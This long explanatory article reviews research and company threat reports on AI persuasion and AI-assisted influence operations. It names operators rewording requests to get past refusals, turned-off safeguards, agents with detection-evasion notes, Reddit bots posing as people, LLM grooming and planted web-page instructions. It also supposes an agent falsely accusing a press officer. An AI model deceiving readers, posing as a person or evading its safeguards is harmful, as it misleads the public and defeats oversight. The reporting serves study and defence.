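| Lin and colleagues, US election | More than 2,300 | Random assignment to a chat for either candidate | 2 to 3 points | About a third after a month |
| Chen and colleagues | 19,145 | Unrelated video or blank page; campaign advertisements | Support for the immigration policy up 20 percentage points, against 13.5 for the advertisement | Outcome measured immediately |
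| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | Non-political chat; human persuaders | 12.9 points, against 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months, against 0.4 for humans |

The last row covers only conversations whose participants answered the later survey. The remaining effect of the human conversations, 0.4 points, is indistinguishable from zero, and that of the AI conversations is small. The effect on donations had also vanished about four and a half months later. A single conversation just before a vote could still matter, but an operator who wanted lasting change would probably have to talk to the same people repeatedly. Agents make repeated conversations cheap, although none of these experiments tested how their effects add up.

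The 2026 study also traced the models' advantage to the length and speed of their replies, which a covert campaign may have to give up. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the AI to write at human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. An agent that poses as a retired nurse in a gardening group has to write like one, so it cannot overwhelm other members with facts, though it might still argue as well as a champion debater.

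### How much personal tailoring adds

Experiments by two research teams found little benefit from tailoring AI messages to each reader's personality and politics, a common focus of worries about AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They told the model what the participant thought and why, trained it on conversations that included personal details, and chose replies using those details. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than 1. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points in the 2025 experiments, although Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

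These tests tailored the argument but not the speaker. A swarm can tailor both, for example by having a persona who seems to work at a hospital make a claim about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that beliefs about the speaker matter. In its experiment, 2,144 people each talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. A persona that appears to be a like-minded neighbour would avoid that kind of distrust and might gain trust that no chatbot gets, though how much is unknown.

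### Persuasion and accuracy

The models persuaded mainly by supplying claims that sounded like facts. Across the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce the least accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive configurations, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were wrong. The average was fewer than 6 claims, with 16% wrong.

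False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The 2026 study provides further evidence, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Its participants were also hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

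A campaign that does not care about truth benefits from lying mostly because it can skip the work of removing false claims and can argue for positions that few true facts support. Suppose an honest campaign and a dishonest one both use a model that makes 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% are false. The honest campaign has to find and remove six or seven claims, which the dishonest one can leave in. At 0.3 points per claim, the honest campaign would lose about two points of persuasion, in addition to the expense of checking. This estimate is rough because it treats a correlation as if it were a cause.

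An honest campaign may unknowingly mislead people. Lin and colleagues told their models to stick to facts, but some of the models' claims were wrong. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

Most of these experiments measured opinions about policies and candidates. A rumour that the council will close the hospital is different because a reader can check it by ringing the council. Adding supporting detail might be less persuasive for such a rumour, but experiments on policy opinions cannot show whether it is.

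### Credibility and volume

DC Weekly posed as a US news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its articles gave researchers an unusual chance to compare real propaganda from before and after the operators adopted AI. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, and some articles still contained traces of the operators' instructions. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 of the site's articles and found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier months, which they used as the baseline because output had dropped just before the change. They could not rule out that something else changed at the same time.

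They then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten published before the site adopted AI and ten published after. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims, and they did not differ significantly in persuasiveness or in how credible readers found the site. The older articles came largely from RT, a Russian state outlet, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan US site, so the AI versions were being compared with text that people had written to persuade. AI let the operators publish more articles without a measurable loss of quality, but it did not make individual articles more convincing.

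Readers often mistake false election material written by AI for human writing. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) asked 2,340 people in the UK to label such material, including news articles, account profiles, posts and replies, as human or AI writing. Each participant saw equal numbers of items from people and from one of 13 models. For nine of the models, participants labelled the AI items "human" more than half the time. The highest rate was 62%, for the open-weight model Llama 3.

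Someone guessing at random would label half the items "human", so a score near 50% means readers could not tell AI items from human ones. These readers were looking for AI, which people scrolling through a feed seldom do. The newest model in the test dates from April 2024, and newer models generally did better. Local material was harder to fake, and Londoners who read false claims about a changed election date labelled AI items "human" only 44% of the time, averaged over all the models.

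The experiment tested whether AI text could pass as human writing, but did not measure whether participants believed what it said. Where participants mistook more AI text for human writing, they also mistook more human writing for AI, which puts honest writers at a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues note that this pattern is partly due to the design, since people would expect about half of the items to be fake.

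### Many voices that seem to agree

The swarm theorists worry most about false consensus. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), the University of British Columbia's announcement of the *Science* article, calls this "synthetic consensus". Only a few experiments come close to testing it, and their results are mixed.

The posts tested in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) were the closest to what a swarm would produce. The messages came from two real campaigns, one alleging that the 2020 US election was stolen and the other spreading a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Each of 1,200 Americans saw a message repeated word for word, versions of it reworded by ChatGPT, or only unrelated posts. In the first two groups, seven of every ten posts carried the message.

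The reworded posts slightly raised people's estimates of how widely others accepted the campaign's story, and the exact copies did not raise them significantly. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that rewording creates more false consensus than copying. Neither kind of repetition increased belief in the claims across the whole sample, though in an exploratory analysis the reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. The experiment therefore gives weak support to the theory's first step, that repeated posts make a view look common, and almost none to the next step, that people then adopt the view.

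The test may also have been too hard. By 2024 most participants had firm opinions about the 2020 election, and few believed the claims to begin with. The effect on perceived consensus was larger among people who knew less about the topic, which suggests that a new local rumour would be a better test. Participants also saw all the posts in one sitting, whereas a swarm could spread them over months.

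Experiments with groups of chatbots have found stronger effects. In Song, Tan and colleagues' *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five agents. Those who faced a group felt more pressure to conform and changed their opinions more. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three agents. The agents either all opposed the participant, split with two supporting and one opposing, or started with that split before the two supporters gradually switched sides. On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and most. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The results on factual questions are worrying because rumours can concern matters of fact, such as whether a hospital will close.

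These studies are small, and they share a flaw as tests of false consensus. Three hostile agents make more hostile arguments than one, so the participants may have responded to the extra arguments rather than to the agreement among the agents. To separate the two, a study would need to show one group the arguments from a single speaker and another group the same arguments from several speakers. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests* made a similar comparison, but its readers were language models.

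Agreement among agents can also backfire. When agents were repetitive or unresponsive, some of Lee and Lee's participants decided the agents were working together and held more firmly to their original opinions. Others dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and listened to the lone dissenter. A swarm could be designed to avoid these reactions by varying its wording and staging arguments among its personas.

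Suspicion of AI may protect people less as agents become more common. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents met in pairs over 40 rounds and tried to agree on a description. People were less willing to adopt the wording of a partner they thought was AI, but this reluctance shrank when agents made up a large part of the group. Agreeing on a description is very different from changing a vote, however. None of these experiments has shown people many human-looking accounts over weeks, held the arguments constant and then measured what those people believed.

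### The Zurich test on Reddit

One group of researchers studied users of a real forum instead of paid participants. On r/ChangeMyView, a section of the discussion site Reddit, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can mark their view as changed if a reply persuades them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a University of Zurich team had bots post more than a thousand comments there under invented identities. These included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and made it public in April 2025.

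The main objection was that nobody in the forum had agreed to take part. iAfrica reported that the instructions to the AI falsely said the users had given informed consent. The forum also banned AI-generated comments, a rule the researchers admitted to breaking. In an apology quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias answered in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that the experiment was unquestionably unethical and had failed the people it may have manipulated. A false story of sexual assault could do particular harm, since real survivors might respond with their own stories.

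The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers did not follow the recommendations, that the lead researcher received a formal warning, and that the university planned stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the researchers then decided not to publish.

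A draft of the study reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That figure is often cited in discussions of AI persuasion, but it deserves little weight. The study was withdrawn, so other researchers have no final paper to examine. It measured persuasion by how often people marked their view as changed, in a forum whose members had asked to hear the other side. Nobody surveyed those people before and after, or checked whether the change lasted. The bots were compared with whichever users happened to reply, who had no prizes to win and no preparation. The bots could also claim any experience that suited the argument, so the result may be due as much to invented life stories as to AI. The draft added that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, which is some evidence that the bots passed as people.

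Oda, Makovi and colleagues ran a more careful field experiment on Reddit, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), with ethics approval and no sensitive topics. They gave users small public awards from either an openly labelled bot account or an apparently human one. Each award came with a line of praise or a note that the user had won a lottery. Across 2,442 cases, the awards did not make people post more, and lottery awards from the bot made them post less. Users were more likely to write back to the human-looking account, which suggests that such an account could at least start a conversation. The experiment tested activity, not belief, but it suggests that people can be hard to influence in their usual surroundings.

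### From a paid conversation to a feed

Someone who takes part in a persuasion experiment has agreed to read what the model writes. In the 2025 experiments, participants had to stay for at least two turns to be paid, and most stayed longer. The typical conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes. Nobody interrupted with the opposite argument, and the researchers asked for an opinion as soon as the conversation ended. In a feed, the same person can scroll past a message, or read it and then see a post that contradicts it. People who sign up for surveys may also be more willing than others to discuss politics with a stranger.

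The published effects therefore describe people who had the whole conversation, while a campaign's average effect depends on everyone it tries to reach. Suppose a persona's posts appear in the feeds of 1,000 people, and five of them get into a conversation like the ones in the 2026 study. If each moves by 12.9 points, the average across the thousand is 0.06 points. If the effect fades as it did in that study, about 0.01 points remain some months later. The reach figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out people who read the posts without replying, but it shows how a large effect in an experiment can become a tiny one in a population. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. In the four-factor model, the experiments inform only the last factor, the share of those reached who change their view.

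Other differences may make covert personas more persuasive than the experiments suggest. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, whereas people talking to a covert persona would not. The experiments also paired strangers for a single session. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and a persona that had spent months in a small group would be closer to an acquaintance than to a stranger.

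## Reports of real campaigns

Researchers supply the audience in persuasion experiments, but a real campaign has to find its own. Most public knowledge of how campaigns use AI comes from threat reports, in which a company describes misuse of its own product and how it responded. A model maker loses track of the material once it leaves the company's servers, while a social media company sees the posts but not the prompts that produced them. When an operator runs a downloaded model, the evidence comes mainly from platforms, journalists and officials.

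### What people and models did on hosted services

Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. In one, LKM Company, a French advertising agency, filled about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from genuine reporting, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different readers. The operators registered the sites, dictated the format and put invented bylines on the articles. They also gave each site an X account and added more than 250 other accounts to comment on the stories. Anthropic saw little response from real readers and rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

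In a campaign aimed at Malaysia, an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude more for engineering than for writing. It built a platform to sell to political clients. The platform sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by census and electoral data, and ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. It also rewrote news for a fake outlet and helped produce dossiers of invented allegations. A setting controlled how many artificial views each politician would receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views in support of the prime minister. Artificial views add no real audience, but they can make a politician look popular. This campaign was also Category Two.

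An operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, gave Claude topics and talking points, and Claude wrote scripts, posts and briefings. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scored staff articles to help the operator decide whom to dismiss. A local station, Radio Lengo Songo, broadcast the content every day. According to an investigation that Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up and paid for the station in 2017, years before the operation used Claude.

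Three OpenAI reports from the same year describe a similar division of labour. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two campaigns that probably originated in China. One blamed AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. The operators used ChatGPT to write comments, make cartoons and edit their own work reports. They posted the comments and cartoons from fake accounts on X and got almost no response.

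OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) is about the International Burke Institute, a supposed research body in Israel whose index of national "sovereignty" favored Russia. The campaign used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, but little of the institute's website came from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute disputed press coverage of the findings in an unsigned statement.

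In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also ran a fake research centre, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published was those employees' own research. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors.

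| Campaign | What the model did | What people did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles | Set up sites and accounts, chose format and slant | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Built targeting and account software, rewrote news, drafted dossiers | Supplied voter data, chose targets, sought clients | Two |
| Central African radio | Wrote scripts, posts and contracts, scored staff | Supplied talking points, ran the broadcasts | Four |
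| Two Chinese campaigns | Wrote comments, made cartoons, edited work reports | Chose themes, ran fake accounts | One |
| Burke Institute | Wrote promotional posts and replies, made logos | Built the institute, copied its articles | Low Three |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Wrote internal reports and some forgeries | Impersonated officials, recruited researchers | Five |
| Iranian fake journalists | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments | Invented authors, placed articles with editors | Four for articles, Two for comments |

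### The campaigns that found an audience

The three highest ratings in the table went to campaigns that used an existing audience. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles over 15 months, mostly with small and medium-sized publications, although one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Those articles rated two categories higher than the French agency's 8,913, which appeared on sites with no readers of their own. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years and finds that content in real media outlets tends to travel further than posts from fake accounts. Anthropic likewise found that campaigns had the widest genuine reach when state media carried their material.

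The Category Five rating, the highest OpenAI has given, is based on a trick that had little to do with AI. The operators claimed that they had posed by email as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, the Polish press picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning against taking their internal claims at face value. The press coverage and the politician's response are documented, but the operators' role in causing them is less certain.

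AI may have mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT helped its operators write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought they would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. His view is plausible and fits the evidence from DC Weekly, where AI increased output without making the articles less credible. But an editor still has to accept a polished article. The Iranians' mass-produced social media comments, which needed no editor, drew few likes, views or replies.

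Companies don't apply the Breakout Scale consistently. Under Nimmo's definitions, a campaign that is present on several platforms but doesn't spread is in Category Two. Yet Anthropic put an operation in Bangladesh in Category Three. The operation's videos appeared on three platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. OpenAI put the two Chinese campaigns in Category One as activity on a single platform, but the same report described one of them as posting on several. A difference of one category between two campaigns may therefore mean nothing, though the gap between the French agency's sites and the Central African radio station is harder to dismiss.

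### Automation with people in charge

Some operators automated far more than the writing. In Bangladesh, one person produced false news for rural viewers with limited literacy. The stories supported the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. A custom program used Claude to generate fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Other software turned the output into audio and video, and a script queued the videos for YouTube. The operator generated at least 300 false stories this way. Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous, which seems fair, but it worked more like a production line than an agent. Anthropic mentions no step at which the software changed its approach in response to viewers' reactions.

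Another operation came closer to the persistent personas that worry the swarm theorists. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its members shared an agent platform whose long-term memory files included approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. This let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. One operator had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, those contacts did not realise AI was involved. A human committee still approved content, and managers reviewed the work.

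This operation also shows that an agent does not have to spend months earning trust if its operator can use the trust someone else has earned. The activist's contacts already knew him. Anthropic did not measure whether the conversations changed anyone's views.

### Agents on downloaded models

The strongest public claim of autonomous campaigns involves open-weight models. In September 2026, the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used Chinese open-weight models to create hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. US officials called this one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to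 coordinating their messages. They said that in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

Much of this comes from officials whom the newspaper did not name because they lacked permission to speak publicly. Security researchers supported parts of their account, but readers cannot inspect the evidence the way they can when a company publishes the names of the accounts and sites involved. The same sources called the campaigns crude.

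*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the investigation, describes the Iranian campaign's fake accounts, which posed as Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, shared anti-Republican memes and gained nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers what is almost certainly the same network. Meta found 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington and San Diego, and it counted about 79,400 followers.

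Meta, by contrast, attributes the work to "operators" and notes that AI generated some of the content, but does not mention agents opening accounts or coordinating messages. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand, so the size of the network is not evidence of autonomy either. Officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked or chose not to publish, but Meta's report does not confirm their central claim.

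The follower count is also weak evidence of success. It covers accounts that followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, but does not show how many were real people, how many saw a given post or whether anyone changed their mind. Operators can also acquire followers along with an account. In an earlier operation, OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that had been opened under another name in 2014 and had then posted nothing for almost a decade, which suggested that it had been hijacked. The Iranian operators also messaged prominent politicians and news organisations to propose joint content. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these approaches succeeded (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026, as summarised by the Greek news site Skai.gr, 2026).

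The number of followers was not unusual either. In the same report, Meta describes a network from France and Spain, probably working for Russians, with about 184,200 followers on its Facebook Pages. The network had bought some of its fake profiles and spent about $21,400 on advertisements. Meta does not attribute any of its success in gaining followers to agents.

One Israeli campaign is better documented because the company behind it responded. A US security official said that agents from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, had created thousands of accounts to comment on Israel's coming election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Co-founder Maor Sellek denied that the firm runs influence campaigns. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that he described the work as defensive research into how people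 could misuse models with weak safeguards, in this case a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, that only about 1,000 worked, and that their comments had little success.

Sellek disputes the purpose of the project, but he confirms that agents running on an open-weight model controlled about 1,000 accounts on real platforms. That is stronger evidence than the officials' general description, because the firm had no obvious reason to invent it. His account also conflicts with theirs, because if the firm bought the accounts, the agents did not handle every stage of the campaign. Even if the work was research, it involved real people who did not know they were taking part, which critics also objected to in the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

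Meta reports another Israeli network, with more than 1,200 accounts and Pages, that used AI to write comments automatically and boost its main accounts. Its listed targets included France, Togo and the United States but not Israel, so it does not obviously match IntelEye's project. It also used an AI platform's programming interface, so it may have used a hosted model. Meta's cases include no network from China, so we cannot use them to check what officials said about the Chinese campaign.

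Earlier evidence of Chinese interest in such systems came from leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Researchers at Vanderbilt University made the documents public in August 2025. They said the documents described a system that gathered data on individuals, including members of the US Congress, and used AI to produce messages tailored to them. GoLaxy denied building a network of bots. Internal documents and sales material can show what a company planned or promised, but they are poor evidence of what its system achieved.

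### Did agents handle every stage?

News coverage made Meta's findings sound more conclusive than they were. Several articles quoted the company as saying that AI was now part of systems that work "with minimal human intervention". Meta's full phrase was "minimal human intervention per unit of output", and the company said recent developments suggested a move in that direction. The missing words matter because someone who spends a day planning a campaign and then has software write 10,000 comments has done very little work per comment, but has still chosen the target, the message and the accounts.

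A campaign could automate single posts, whole tasks or its strategy. The Bangladeshi operation automated posts and much of the work between them. IntelEye's agents apparently controlled accounts and decided how to comment, which is a larger task. No public evidence shows agents choosing an aim, finding an audience, noticing that a message had failed and revising the strategy over months without a person stepping in.

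The officials' claim and the scepticism about swarms can therefore both be largely right. By October 2026, agents had probably run many stages of some campaigns, possibly including the creation of accounts. But no clear public evidence showed a fully autonomous swarm reaching and influencing many real people. The campaigns that officials considered most autonomous were crude, and the highest-rated campaign in OpenAI's reports depended on a forged email and human operators. OpenAI judged that its October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", as quoted by Antoniuk.

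This may change quickly, because the tools are cheap and operators can run many agents even if the agents work poorly. Some officials feared that similar campaigns would target voters before the US midterm elections in November 2026. The reports discussed here all predate the vote, so they cannot show whether that happened.

### Monitoring and bans by model makers

Operators often reveal themselves through what they type into a hosted model. Anthropic found Iranian propagandists who hid their location but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation. The Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT to write up their own activities, which Linvill told NPR "helped get them caught".

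Detection may still come late. Anthropic says it stopped the French agency's network before it could build a genuine audience, but by then the network had published almost 9,000 articles. Engagement may have been low more because the sites were weak than because of when the ban came.

Refusals during a campaign were partly effective too. Claude refused to help name real people as militants so that Central African security forces would act against them, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected particular people from a serious accusation, even though the wider operation carried on. In the Malaysian campaign, the operators responded to refusals by proposing milder wording until they could continue.

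A company that bans an operation can also help other companies by sharing what it found. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after OpenAI shared information about them, and discovered AI-generated photographs and videos of analysts who did not exist. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender. Tips also come from outside the industry. Investigators from All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the Central African operation.

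Banned operators often come back, though. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts. Operators in Russia, Iran and China used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to reach services that block their countries. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. The operation had returned to ChatGPT and was also using other companies' tools to make videos. A ban by one company also doesn't prevent an operator from using another company's models. Anthropic linked the Central African operator to a Russian organisation known as Politology, and OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was behind the Latin American campaign. Politology was therefore probably using models from two rival American companies on two continents.

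Closing an account does not remove material already online. The Council on Foreign Relations found that the Burke Institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI's report. Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 articles by the fake Iranian authors, took down their author pages. Posts by one persona remained on the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site.

A company that releases an open-weight model has no user account to close when someone misuses it. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), found that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese models, and OpenAI repeated the finding in June. Yet both Chinese campaigns that OpenAI described in June used ChatGPT, and it could not determine why. Some operators evidently still think hosted models are worth the risk of exposure, perhaps because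 these models are better or easier to use. As long as operators keep using them, monitoring will catch some professionals as well as amateurs.

How much bans reduce disinformation is unknown. Companies publish the number of operations they ban, but not how long an operation stops or how much it produces afterwards. Researchers could find out by tracking a campaign's public output before and after a ban, much as Wack and colleagues tracked DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI. If output recovered after a week, the ban would have done little to hinder the operators. A drop lasting months would be much better evidence that bans work.

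### Which campaigns the reports miss

Threat reports cover only the campaigns that somebody detected, so they can make operators look more careless than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 careless campaigns and 100 careful ones, and investigators catch half of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. They would report on 55 campaigns, of which 50, or 91%, are careless, although careless campaigns make up only half of the total. Many of the documented operators did give themselves away, for example by naming their employers or by publishing almost identical articles on several sites within three minutes. Operators who run a downloaded model and make fewer mistakes are less likely to appear in any report.

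This weakens one of Meta's more reassuring conclusions, that detection based on behaviour still works against AI-enabled operations. Meta's evidence is that behavioural signals exposed the networks it removed. That shows the method can catch some networks, but any it missed would not be in the sample. Meta found generative AI in every network it described, even if only in profile photographs, so using AI does not by itself prevent detection.

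Companies also choose what to publish about themselves. A model maker may want to appear vigilant without suggesting that its product is dangerous, and a platform has reason to present its defences as effective. OpenAI had a direct interest in the Chinese campaigns, which criticised the data centres its industry needs and falsely accused it of exposing users' data. OpenAI acknowledged that the campaigns exploited a legitimate debate and found no sign that they had shifted opinion. Still, a company can use a few fake accounts as an excuse to discredit critics who have no connection to them.

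Operators must justify their budgets to superiors or clients, so their internal reports and dashboards are likely to overstate results. Anthropic could not verify the Malaysian platform's figures, which included millions of views for one official's account. Even a careful company can contradict itself about a campaign's impact. In its overview, Anthropic describes testimony that operators linked to the United Arab Emirates had secretly written as delivered at the UN Human Rights Council, but in its account of the case, it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

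Low engagement can also hide important effects. The operation that impersonated an Iranian activist received only a Category Two rating, but its operators analysed about 52,000 messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also grouped potential targets by details such as city, political alignment and arrest history. Those people could come to harm even if no post ever spread. The rating would also miss any slow change in the contacts' opinions, and a model maker could not measure that change either, because it has at most the messages.

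## Agents that spread falsehoods their operators did not intend

Threat reports describe people who set out to deceive, but an agent can also publish falsehoods that its operator never wanted. For example, a town newspaper might use an agent to search the web each night and post a bulletin of local news. The agent might repeat a false report that the hospital is closing, or follow an instruction that an outsider planted in a web page. It might also publish something untrue without an outsider's involvement, such as accusing a press officer of a cover-up after the officer ignores its emails.

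### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and found that a company in Russian-occupied Crimea ran it. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites appear to have few readers. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's X accounts averaged 23 followers.

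The American Sunlight Project, the US non-profit that made the estimate, concluded that the sites were probably meant for AI systems rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM (large language model) grooming". It inferred this from the network's size and tiny audience. Nobody has published instructions from the network's owners that would confirm this.

Such articles could reach an AI system through training data that a developer collects from the web, or through a search that a chatbot runs while answering a question. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the network's sites from its training data. NewsGuard doubts that blocking the sites is enough, because the network keeps adding new ones and copies its claims from sources that would not be blocked.

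Training on state media seems to affect models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in one language, Uyghur. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. Neither finding shows that the Pravda network has had a similar effect.

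### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, asked ten chatbots about 15 of the network's claims. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app when they were asked why he had done so.

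Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in April 2025, a month after that audit appeared (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They put 13 questions to four popular chatbots from two countries and repeated each question several times. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified.

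Much of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a propagandist, and some of these tried to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. An honest operator would not write such prompts. *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?* (Walter and Muros, 2025) reports an unpublished NewsGuard figure of about 16% for false answers to the other two kinds of prompt. That could be 16% of the 300 answers to those prompts, or 16% of all 450 answers, which would make the rate for those prompts 24%. Either way, the propagandist's prompts produced more than half of the false answers.

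Scoring also affects the results. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. NewsGuard also included several less popular chatbots.

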